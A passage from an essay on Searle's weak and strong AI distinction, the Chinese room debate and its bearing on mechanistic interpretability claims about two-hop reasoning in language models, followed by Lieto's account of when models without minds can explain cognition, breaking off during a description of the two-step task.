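# Weak and Strong AI in Mechanistic Interpretability: When an Account of a Model's Reasoning Simulates Cognition Without Duplicating It

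## Weak AI, strong AI and the inside of a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computation inside it, rather than just its input and output text. Researchers in the field often describe their findings in words for mental acts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) reported a case in which the company's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku "performs 'two-hop' reasoning 'in its head'" to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. A hop is one step from fact to fact, here from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the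 first hop leads to Stevie Wonder and the second to his mother. They call the unspoken middle term, Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity.

Someone who writes such a sentence claims at least that the network computes something that stands for Texas somewhere between prompt and answer, and that the answer depends on it. Lindsey and colleagues explain their own phrase in roughly this way. They write that the answer "hinges on a chain of several intermediate computational steps", and they use "in its head" to mean only that these steps happen before the network outputs a word, rather than in text it writes out along the way. But a reader could also take the sentence to mean that the network reasons in the same sense that a person does, or that the way it arrives at Austin shows how people do. Popular accounts make it harder to tell which meaning is intended. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a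 large language model* (2025), a public summary of the same research, puts quotation marks around "thinking" when it describes how Claude picks a rhyme, but not when it describes Claude as thinking in a conceptual space that several languages share.

### Searle's two kinds of AI

The philosopher John Searle named the two sides of this choice in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), when he asked what significance to attach to computer simulations of human abilities. According to weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, the computer is "a very powerful tool" for studying the mind because it lets people state hypotheses more precisely and test them more rigorously. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program "really is a mind" that literally understands things, and its program is itself the explanation of how humans understand them.

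Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. A man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? People say no, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's program could print the same answer because it contained a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. Defenders of strong AI, as Searle described them, drew two conclusions from this:

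- the machine literally understands the story;
- what the machine and its program do explains the human ability to understand it.

Strong AI, as Searle defined it, holds that a suitably programmed machine has cognitive states of its own and that the program "thereby" explains human cognition, because the machine has those states. But if a machine understood stories by a route that no human brain takes, the first claim would be true of it and the second false. Whether a program that understands nothing could still explain human understanding is a separate question. Searle attacked both claims with the Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program is not enough for a mind. He did not object to weak AI, at least in the article that presented the thought experiment.

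Searle also set aside a third way of talking, in which mental words are only figurative. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, but we don't mean that the door has a mind. Searle thought there would be nothing to discuss if people meant "understands" only in that sense when they applied it to computers. His opponents were people who meant it literally, such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote that the understanding they claimed for computers was exactly the same as that of human beings.

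For Searle, the target of explanation was the human mind, and the program was either a tool for studying it or another mind. In interpretability, the target is usually the trained network, and the tool is the researchers' account of it, such as a diagram or a simplified algorithm. That account may involve no claim about human psychology, but its use of the word "reasoning" still raises the question of literal mental states. On a weak reading, "reasoning" names a causal role, in which certain internal states stand for intermediate facts and the output depends on them. On a strong reading, the network literally reasons. Unlike the door metaphor, the weak reading can be shown false by experiment.

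Since 1980, "weak AI" has picked up another meaning, close to "AI that isn't very good yet". The Open University's course page *Weak artificial intelligence* quotes Searle's definition, then describes weak AI as a practical engineering discipline that aims to build systems with "recognisable, if limited, intelligent behaviour". That second description is closer to what people call narrow AI, meaning systems that handle a small range of tasks, whereas general AI would handle about as wide a range as a person does. How many tasks a system can handle is a separate question from whether it has a mind. Schank's program handled only simple stories, yet it was Searle's main example of a strong AI claim. Searle also quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who held that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Conversely, a psychologist who used a system of enormous range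 purely as a tool for testing hypotheses would be doing weak AI.

### What happens between prompt and answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and outputs new tokens one at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of layers. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a high score for "8" makes "8" a likely continuation. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, vary with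 the prompt, while the weights are set during training and stay the same from prompt to prompt.

Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions: at the position of "is" it can bring in information from "legs" and "webs", in proportions that it calculates afresh for each prompt. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies again; the units in the middle are the neurons. If *h* is the residual stream on entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

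*h′* = *h* + Attn(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

and passes *h″* to the next layer. Because every step is an addition, the final vector is the sum of the initial one and all the blocks' contributions. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out, this is what allows researchers to ask how much each component contributed to an answer.

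The obvious way to explain such a network, writing down what each neuron responds to, works for some neurons but fails for many because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts must share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

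So researchers look for patterns across many neurons instead. A feature is a pattern that researchers treat as representing something, and it is often a direction in the space of activations. In the simplest case, they measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activation vector onto its direction, and they change its strength by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction. Barez and colleagues' definition requires that a feature's activity predict the presence of a concept and also affect what the network does about it. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the passages of text on which it is most active. The notion of a feature is still loose, and Lindsey and colleagues, who worked with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, call it "fuzzy".

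A circuit is a set of features or components together with the causal connections by which they produce some behaviour. Some researchers look for a circuit behind a whole ability, such as comparing numbers, and check it against a collection of prompts. Others trace what happened on a single prompt, and their usual product is an attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active on it and the candidate outputs, plus error nodes for whatever the features fail to capture. An arrow from node *s* to node *t* has the strength

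*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is how active *s* is and *w* is the weight of the connection from *s* to *t*. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The sums come out this neatly because the method holds the attention proportions fixed at the values they had on that prompt. The cost is that the graph shows which information moved from one position to another but not why the network moved it.

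Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune it, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then group similar features by hand into supernodes. A more basic limitation is that the features belong to a replacement model, which researchers train to approximate parts of the network in a more readable form. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the network itself. Researchers test it through interventions, in which they change an activation inside the original network and observe the downstream effects.

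### A circuit with four nodes

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the work as a cycle of decomposition, description and validation. The spider prompt is small enough to take through one full cycle. The graph below and its numbers are made up for illustration, but the experiment that follows is real.

Decomposition yields four nodes: a feature for "spins webs", a feature for "spider", a feature for "number of legs", and the output "8". Description means drawing the arrows:

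spins webs → spider → "8"

number of legs → "8"

Suppose the "spider" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to "8" has a weight of 1.5, which gives an arrow of strength 3, and "number of legs" contributes 1. Three quarters of the push towards "8" then comes through "spider". This is a two-hop account, in which the network goes from webs to "spider" and then to "8". Alternatively, the network may take a shortcut, going straight from webs to eight legs because the two appear together so often in the training text, while "spider" activates without affecting the answer. Both accounts fit the output, which is 8 either way.

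An intervention can distinguish these two possibilities. If the network reaches its answer through "spider", replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer to 6. If it uses the shortcut, the answer should stay at 8. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that this swap changed a Claude model's answer to 6. The researchers had located "spider" using a technique that finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the network more likely to produce that word later. They did not use an attribution graph to locate it.

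*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives results for 50 two-hop prompts. Swapping the middle term moved the matching new answer to first place in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also had to rule out the possibility that the "spider" pattern contains a little of "8" and the "ant" pattern a little of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To do this, they compared it with a swap of the answers themselves. Swapping the middle term took effect earlier in the stack of layers, by a median of about 17%, as one would expect if the network works out the animal first and then the number of legs.

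Parts of this work can now be automated. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated pipeline analysed 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. In 97 of them, it found a group of features for that intermediate step. Setting the group to zero made the correct answer less likely and doubling it made the correct answer more likely, including on questions the network had at first got wrong. People can accept these results whether they think machines can literally reason or find the idea absurd.

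### Where the field stands, and what to ask

By late 2026, researchers can extract millions of features from a large network and trace parts of the computation behind individual outputs. Barez and colleagues still judge the resulting explanations to be often incomplete and hard to scale to long texts. They also count evaluation among the field's most pressing problems, since researchers often accept an explanation because it is intuitively plausible.

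Two general questions come before any particular finding. Could running the right program ever be enough for having a mind? And can a model that has no mind still explain one? After that, anyone faced with a claim like "the network performs two-hop reasoning" can ask, in this order:

1. What are the researchers trying to explain: human thought, the network, or the network's behaviour on a certain kind of prompt?
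2. Does their account match the steps by which the network gets its output, or only the output?
3. Does the network run the particular algorithm they ascribe to it, or would a different one fit the same evidence?
4. What justifies the label on a feature, such as "Texas" or "spider"?
5. Which mental words does the evidence support, and in what sense of those words?

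## Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for a mind

Searle recommended testing any theory of mind by supposing that your own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work, and asking what that would be like. The Chinese room applies this test to the theory that minds are programs. If that theory is right, a person should be able to run such a program and see what happens.

### The room

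In the thought experiment, Searle sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another, and which symbols to pass back out. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, which is what Searle means by calling them "formal". Without telling him, the people outside call the first batch a "script" (like the background knowledge about restaurants in Schank's program), the second a "story", and the third "questions" about the story. They call the symbols he passes out "answers" and the English rules "the program".

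In time, Searle gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories in English, and his answers to questions about those look equally good from outside. But he knows the English story is about a man and a hamburger, while he has no idea what the Chinese one is about. Searle concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing either, since it has only what he has when he answers in Chinese.

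Searle was more careful about the claim that Schank's program explains how people understand stories. He thought the room showed that a program isn't sufficient for understanding, but people might still run programs, and doing so might contribute to their understanding. He called this "an empirical possibility". He admitted that he hadn't shown it to be false, and objected only that nobody had given the slightest reason to think it true. So he thought he had refuted the claim that the machine understands, but not the claim that its program helps to explain human understanding. The thought experiment would be consistent with good psychological evidence that people follow something like Schank's scripts.

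### The argument in four lines

In 1984, Searle gave the argument a more general form, meant to cover every possible program. David Cole sets out this version in *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In this argument, syntax means the shapes of symbols and the rules for rearranging them, and semantics means what the symbols are about.

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
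2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor suffices for it. **(the disputed premise)**
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Searle uses the room to support premise 3. Inside it, he has all the syntax, but the symbols still mean nothing to him.

Some critics think that the trouble starts with the phrase "programs by themselves". The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument like this: recipes are syntactic, syntax doesn't suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe doesn't suffice for making a cake. A recipe on paper isn't crumbly, of course, but something crumbly comes out when a cook follows it. In the same way, a program on a shelf does nothing, whereas a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. (Searle himself later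 decided that he had conceded too much, because whether anything runs a program at all depends on an observer's interpretation.)

Searle had already tried to rebut this argument in 1980. He wrote that whatever other effects a particular computer has, someone could run the same program on a system that obviously lacks them. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had described how to build a computer out of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If the program were enough for understanding, the paper and stones would understand too. Searle found that absurd, but a defender of strong AI will ask him to justify that judgment.

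### The man and the system

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle added that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might count as understanding things, since one can describe digestion as information processing too.

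However, memorising the rules may not turn the man into the system. Cole and the philosopher Ned Block compare the result to multiple personality, with two persons in one head. Cole points out that Schank's program answered only a few questions about restaurants, whereas a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't be Searle's, because his height and his breakfast would have no influence on them. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that there is none. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

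In *Searle's Inside Man*, Zinbiel makes a similar point by adding a second slot to the room. If someone uses the new slot to ask the man in English whether he knows what the conversation has been about, he says no. If they ask the same question in Chinese through the old slot, the rules produce a yes. The man answers "no" without consulting the rules, so his answer is poor evidence about the rest of the room. The Chinese "yes" isn't much better evidence, since a program good enough to pass for a Chinese speaker would produce it whether or not anything understood.

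Daniel Dennett, one of Searle's most persistent critics, wrote in The New York Review of Books that it is a mistake to conclude that a whole system doesn't understand Chinese just because none of its parts do. He compared this to looking for the part of a person that enjoys pizza, when no part does. The physicist Roger Penrose, on the other hand, finds it very implausible that the man's work could produce a disembodied understanding that never affects his own consciousness.

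The critics are right that "the man doesn't understand" doesn't entail "nothing here understands". This doesn't show that the system understands, and Searle was right to complain about people who simply insisted that it did. But he claimed to have a proof, so the stalemate weakens his case more than theirs.

### Robots and word vectors

People learn what a hamburger is partly by seeing and eating hamburgers, and the man in the room has no such contact with what his symbols stand for. The psychologist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol-grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains it with a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more symbols. The robot reply is that the computer should have a body, with a camera to see and arms to act.

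Searle's first response to the robot reply was that anyone who makes it has conceded that thinking isn't just symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and only follows the rules as before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling paper in a robot's head is the wrong sort of connection between symbols and the world. We may not know what the right sort is, but the failure of one connection doesn't show that every connection would fail.

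Language models have revived this part of the debate. Brinz (2025), in *The Flashcard Sorter*, observes that Searle's thought experiment fits old-fashioned AI, which used explicit symbols and rules, whereas language models operate on vectors and learn how to get from input to output. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further and declares the classic argument dead. It argues that a language model places words in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree", and that a word's position captures much of its meaning. Models that also process images can recognise an apple through a phone camera, which is roughly what the robot reply called for.

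But Searle's story works the same way whether the rules are about symbols or numbers. A trained network does arithmetic, which a person could do by hand with a table of its weights and an enormous amount of time. The map of word meanings would then be in the room, on paper, and the man would still not know what a hamburger is. Anyone who says that the map gives the room semantics has to attribute the semantics to the room as a whole, which is the systems reply again.

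Even so, language models make it harder to accept another of Searle's claims, that the meaning of a computer's symbols is only in the minds of its programmers and users. The claim was plausible for Schank's program, because Schank and his colleagues had written in what it "knew" about restaurants. But nobody wrote the "spider" pattern into Claude. It arose in training, and replacing it with the "ant" pattern changes Claude's answer whether or not anyone interprets the patterns. Searle could still say that "spider" is only the researchers' name for the pattern, but he would have to explain why it affects the answer as a representation of spiders would.

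According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers remain deeply divided on whether these systems understand language. Part of the disagreement is about what understanding requires. In 2010, Searle said his argument had shown that a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality", where intentionality is the property of being about something. His 1980 paper mentions consciousness in passing, although Nonzero objects that it never does, and no step of the argument relies on it. If understanding does require consciousness, then showing that a system has a good map of word meanings, or a camera, won't settle whether it understands.

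### Simulating every neuron

In the reply to Searle that bears most directly on interpretability, a program simulates the sequence of neuron firings in a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. Proponents of this reply argue that if we deny that the machine understands the story, we must also deny that the speaker does.

Searle thought this an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say, since strong AI had treated the mind as software that one could study without knowing how the brain works. He answered the reply anyway, by giving the man a large set of water pipes and valves in place of the paper. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open, and once he has opened them, a Chinese answer comes out at the other end. Searle wrote that neither the man nor the pipes understand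 Chinese. The pipes reproduce the formal structure of what the neurons do, but not the brain's ability to produce states that are about anything.

Here Searle's critics assume everything an interpretability researcher could hope to find, with each internal step in the right order and a perfect match with a human brain. Searle still denies that this is enough for a mind. He says explicitly that his objection is not that a machine might produce the right answers by different principles from ours. Suppose researchers showed that Claude gets from Dallas to Austin by exactly the steps a human brain takes. They would have learned a great deal about Claude, and perhaps about people, but Searle would deny that they had shown that Claude literally reasons.

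The water pipes are a weaker example than the original room. In the room, Searle could report from the inside that he didn't understand Chinese. With the pipes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he relies on the intuition that plumbing doesn't understand things. Gottfried Leibniz used a similar intuition in 1714, when he imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as big as a mill and seeing only parts pushing one another, never anything to explain a perception. But someone walking around inside an enlarged brain would find no better explanation, since they would see only cells and squirts of neurotransmitter.

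In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that classical symbol-manipulating AI was unlikely to produce a conscious machine, but thought that systems modelled on the brain might. They compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker endorsed the comparison, arguing that a hand moves far too slowly to make visible light and that a man with a rule book works too slowly for us to recognise what he does as understanding. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also a critic of Searle, doubts that speed matters, because if some beings thought a thousand times faster than we do, that wouldn't mean we don't understand our own languages. The comparison still shows that failing to see something in a slow and unfamiliar system is weak evidence that it isn't there.

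A harder case for Searle comes from replacing neurons one at a time. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons swapping the cells of someone's brain for chips with the same inputs and outputs. The person would keep talking as before but, if Searle is right, would at some point stop meaning anything by it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the patient is called Otto, and Searle operates the artificial neurons by radio from inside the Chinese room. If Otto stopped understanding English, he would never notice, or at least could never say that he had, because the rest of his nervous system would behave exactly as it did before. If Searle insists that Otto's understanding fades anyway, then understanding makes no difference to anything Otto says, including his claims that he understands.

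### When an explanation removes the reason to ascribe a mind

Some critics combined all three replies. They imagined a robot that behaves just like a person and has a brain-shaped computer in its head that simulates all the synapses of a human brain. Searle agreed that believing this robot had a mind would be rational, even irresistible, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought the robot's behaviour would be reason enough for the belief, and that the brain-shaped computer would give no further support.

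Then he supposed that we look inside and find a man who follows a set of rules, taking in meaningless symbols from the robot's sensors and sending others to its motors. We would then regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". The hypothesis that it had a mind would be "unwarranted and unnecessary", because we could account for everything it did without one. By contrast, Searle said, we ascribe minds to apes and dogs because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

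Searle uses the Chinese room to argue that a program can't produce understanding, but his dummy example is about evidence. People ascribe a mind to something in order to explain its behaviour, so they lose their reason for doing so once they can explain the behaviour by a program. Interpretability researchers are trying to produce this kind of explanation. If they ever traced every step Claude takes to reach its answers, then on Searle's view those answers would no longer be grounds for ascribing a mind to it.

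Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that findings about the internals of language models make it increasingly hard to maintain that these systems merely imitate linguistic patterns, provided one has a theory of understanding to fit the findings into. They add that the networks differ from human minds in running many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. Herbert Simon, whom Searle had quoted as an opponent in 1980, and Stuart Eisenstadt later argued that understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person, because we can see exactly how the machine works.

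Suppose neuroscientists could follow every nerve impulse from a woman's ear to her mouth as she answers a question. They could explain her answer without mentioning understanding, but nobody would conclude that she hadn't understood the question. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to arguments that mental states are superfluous, and they cite the Chinese room as the classic example in computing. They say such an argument works only if the mechanical explanation is better than the mental one and accepting one means rejecting the other. Anyone who uses the argument against machines must therefore either apply it to humans as well or say why the two explanations compete only in the case of machines.

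Some philosophers do think that nerve impulses and desires compete as causes of human action. If nerve impulses are sufficient to move my arm, it is hard to see how my wanting to move it could contribute anything. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge this worry and quote Fodor's reply that if his wanting isn't literally responsible for his reaching, then practically everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world". Most people would reject the argument before they gave up the idea that they do things because they want to.

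Grzankowski and colleagues question whether the mechanical explanation is better, because "it's just matrix multiplication" explains every output of a language model without predicting any of them. They are right about the slogan, but a good circuit account can be used to make predictions. The two-hop account of the spider prompt, for example, correctly predicted what the "ant" swap would do. To object to a complete and well-tested circuit, they would therefore have to rely on their point about competition.

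Searle does explain why he treats people and machines differently. He wrote that we would stop ascribing a mind to the robot once we knew that its behaviour came from a formal program and that the causal properties of its material were irrelevant. In a person, on his view, those causal properties produce the mind, so neuroscientists who describe them are describing how understanding comes about, not giving a rival explanation. But this works only if a program can't produce a mind. The Chinese room was supposed to prove that, and the robot example gives no new reason to believe it to someone the room didn't convince.

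In clearer cases, an explanation does remove the reason for a mental ascription. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to tap out the answers to sums, until people discovered that he was responding to unconscious cues from his trainer. This explanation competes with the claim that he was doing arithmetic, because nothing in it amounts to adding. Calling a network's process "two-hop reasoning" would be wrong in much the same way if the network answered the spider prompt by the shortcut. But finding that it goes through "spider" does not undermine the claim that it performs two-hop reasoning in the weak sense. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves think a competing explanation is plausible when a language model reports conscious experiences, since it learned from many human descriptions of such experiences.

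So a complete circuit explanation wouldn't remove the grounds for every mental description at once. Whether a description still had grounds would depend on what was in the circuit and which mental word people used. Searle, who meant literal understanding, would have regarded the "spider" step as another formal state.

### What Searle allows

Searle still held that machines can think. Human beings are machines, he said, and they think. An artificial machine with nerve cells sufficiently like ours could think too, because "if you can exactly duplicate the causes, you can duplicate the effects." Martians might also have minds, even with brains made of different stuff, but he considered this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) allowed that, for all we know, a thinking machine might be made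 out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. But he denied that anything could think solely because it ran a program.

Some critics said that future engineers would build whatever causal processes a mind needs, and that this would be AI too. Searle replied that he had no objection, but that these critics were no longer defending the thesis he was attacking, which was that mental processes are computations over formal symbols.

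However, Searle never said which causal powers of the brain matter. The philosopher Margaret Boden argued that psychologists care about the brain's chemistry because of the information it carries, and Pinker located the relevant powers in the pattern of connections between neurons. If they are right, a suitable program running on a suitable machine might have those powers. But nobody yet knows how to check a computer chip for them if Searle is right.

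Interpretability describes a network's weights, activations and their effects on one another, and these stay the same when engineers move the network from one kind of chip to another. So if Searle is right, researchers could not use a circuit to show that a network understands anything, or to rule out that the machine running it does.

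## Lieto's argument that a model without a mind can explain one

Searle left open whether a program that understands nothing, such as Schank's, could still help to explain how people understand stories. Antonio Lieto, who works on AI and cognitive science at the University of Salerno, has tried to specify when such a model explains anything.

Lieto states his general position in *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds* (2021), in a passage that Wikipedia's *Weak AI* quotes. He writes that "artificial models of brain and mind can be used to understand mental phenomena" without our pretending that the models are those phenomena. He therefore thinks that present-day cognitive modelling fits weak AI, and that people are confused if they take every cognitively inspired system for an attempt at strong AI.

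### Testing an explanation and being one

In Searle's division, programs are "themselves the explanations" only under strong AI, while under weak AI people use them to test proposed explanations. This leaves no obvious place for a program that explains our cognitive states without having any itself.

Models like that are common in other sciences. In Scientific American in 1990, Searle himself compared weak AI to the use of computer models in studying the weather, economics and molecular biology. A simulated storm produces no real rain, but meteorologists can use it to explain a real storm if what drives the simulation corresponds to what drives the storm.

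Lieto (2022), in *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid*, describes how cognitive scientists do the same with minds. He calls the procedure the simulative method and traces it to the cybernetics of the 1940s:

1. A researcher forms a hypothesis *M* about the mechanism by which a natural system *S* produces some behaviour *B* in conditions *C*.
2. The researcher builds an artificial system *A* that implements *M*.
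3. The researcher puts *A* in conditions *C* and compares its behaviour with that of *S*.

If the two behave alike, *M* can at least produce *B*, and the researcher may conclude that *M* has some explanatory role. If they don't, the researcher may drop *M*.

In this description *M* is the explanation and *A* is the equipment for testing it, which is what Searle meant by weak AI. But Lieto also says that some artificial systems are themselves meant to have "a direct explanatory role". In practice the difference is small, because if *A* implements *M* and little else, one can read the explanation directly from the program. Lieto goes further than Searle mainly by setting conditions for which programs make good tools, which Searle's definition of weak AI leaves out. Lieto thinks that most of today's successful AI systems are useless for explaining people, however well they perform.

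One of Lieto's examples of a program that does explain something is an old puzzle solver by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. It solves puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and only D = 5 is given. T is 0, because 5 + 5 ends in 0. The column O + E ends in O, so E must be 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E is 9. R is odd, because it is the last digit of L + L plus a carried 1. It is also more than 6, because it equals 5 + G plus a carried 1, so it must be 7, since E is already 9. A is then 4, because A + A plus a carried 1 ends in 9.

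Someone who takes the letters in this order never has to remember alternatives or go back and undo a guess. The program takes them in this order because it has only a small short-term memory. People take them in roughly the same order, which is evidence that they too work one step at a time with little short-term memory. Their eye movements and what they say while thinking aloud can provide more evidence. Newell and Simon believed that such programs literally understand, but one can accept what the program suggests about human memory without sharing that belief.

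The same argument applies to the diagrams that interpretability researchers draw. The fact that an attribution graph doesn't reason about Texas is no objection to using it to explain how Claude gets from "Dallas" to "Austin".

### Jets, cats and constraints

Lieto calls a model functional if it produces the same outputs as a person from the same inputs, by whatever means, and structural if its internal parts and procedures also resemble the person's in specified ways. The term "functional" comes from functionalism, which Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960. Functionalism defines a mental state by its role, including its relations to other mental states, and not by what it is made of. Some AI designers took from this the weaker idea that a program explains a human ability if it matches a person's inputs and outputs.

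In his lecture slides *Scienze Cognitive Computazionali e Intelligenza Artificiale*, Lieto concludes that a purely functional model is a black box, which predicts but has no explanatory power. A jet flies, for example, but nobody could learn from it how a bird flaps its wings. Lieto adds that nobody can interpret such a model's failures either. If AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, lost a game, we couldn't learn from the loss why a human player would have lost it. In a passage that Bianchini (2023) quotes in a review of Lieto's book, Lieto says that functional systems are models of cognition only if somebody adds "structural constraints" to them.

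The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wrote in 1979 that placing no constraints on a model gives us the functionalism of a Turing machine, while placing every possible constraint on it reproduces a whole human being. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener had made a similar point in 1945, when they remarked that the best model of a cat would be another cat, or perhaps the same one. A second cat would be a perfectly accurate model, but we would understand it no better than the first. Lieto (2024) notes in *Evitare la trappola comportamentista e la confusione tra sistemi human-like e human-level*, his slides for a talk in Turin, that even with a complete simulation of a creature as simple as the roundworm *C. elegans*, biologists struggle to understand it fully and test hypotheses on it.

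So useful models lie between the jet and the cat. They keep some features of the natural system and leave out others, and Lieto treats "functional" and "structural" as the two ends of a scale. He also holds that no level of detail is privileged. Newell and Simon's program contains nothing like a neuron, but its small memory is a real constraint at the level of the steps people go through. Bianchini calls this view "somewhat controversial", because some researchers think only a model of symbols and rules can be right, and others insist on neurons and bodies.

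A purely functional model therefore gives no insight into how people do what they do, but it may still show what one part of a system contributes. Lieto discusses an experiment in which researchers replaced a neural pathway in lampreys with an electromechanical device. The device picked up signals from certain neurons and made the movements predicted by the researchers' hypothesis about what the pathway did. The lamprey stayed upright about as well as before. Lieto says this gives no insight into how the missing tissue worked, since the device was built to share only its inputs and outputs. But the result did support the researchers' hypothesis about which outputs the tissue produced from which inputs. He calls this an indirect explanatory role, and he allows it for functional components inside larger systems.

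### The ascription fallacy

People often skip the question of structure. As Lieto describes their reasoning, they see an AI system give the same output as a human. Psychologists explain the human output by some competence *C*, such as the ability to plan, so people conclude that the AI system has *C* too. If the system then does better than humans, they conclude that it has even more of *C*, and they soon move on to claims about intentions and the end of the world.

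Lieto and his co-authors call it the ascription fallacy to infer that two systems have the same competence because they produce the same outputs. Admirers of Clever Hans committed it when they concluded that the horse could add because he tapped out the right answers, as a child who can add would. Pointing out the fallacy shows only that the output doesn't establish the competence, and the system could still have it.

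Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, make this charge against a particular language model. (Lieto is one of the authors, and the Lapiths were the people who fought the centaurs in Greek myth.) Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Binz and colleagues trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than ten million decisions by human participants. According to Da Pelo and colleagues, its creators make three main claims for it:

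- Centaur predicts what people will do in a wide range of experiments, including some with a changed cover story.
- After the extra training, its internal activations are more closely aligned with human brain activity.
- This makes it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

Da Pelo and colleagues accept that Centaur predicts very well, but find this unsurprising because it was trained to match human choices. They argue that many different mechanisms could produce the same choices, so the match can't show that Centaur uses the human one. They object to the brain data on similar grounds, since two systems doing the same task may show correlated activity because of the task, even if their processes differ.

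### Rockets and aliens

The critics focus on one experiment, the two-step task, which Binz and colleagues used both for the changed cover story and for the comparison with brain activity. A player chooses between two rockets. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. On the planet, the player chooses between two aliens, each of whom may have treasure. The chance that a given alien has treasure drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

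Psychologists designed the task to separate two ways of learning. A model-free player repeats whatever has paid off. After each outcome, the player moves the value *Q* of the chosen action a little way towards what happened:

new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × *δ*

Here *δ* is the difference between the reward and the player's expectation, and *α* is the learning rate. A model-based player uses knowledge of where the rockets go. The value of a rocket is then the value of each planet, weighted by the chance of landing there:

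*Q*(rocket) = Σ *T*(rocket, planet) × *V*(planet)

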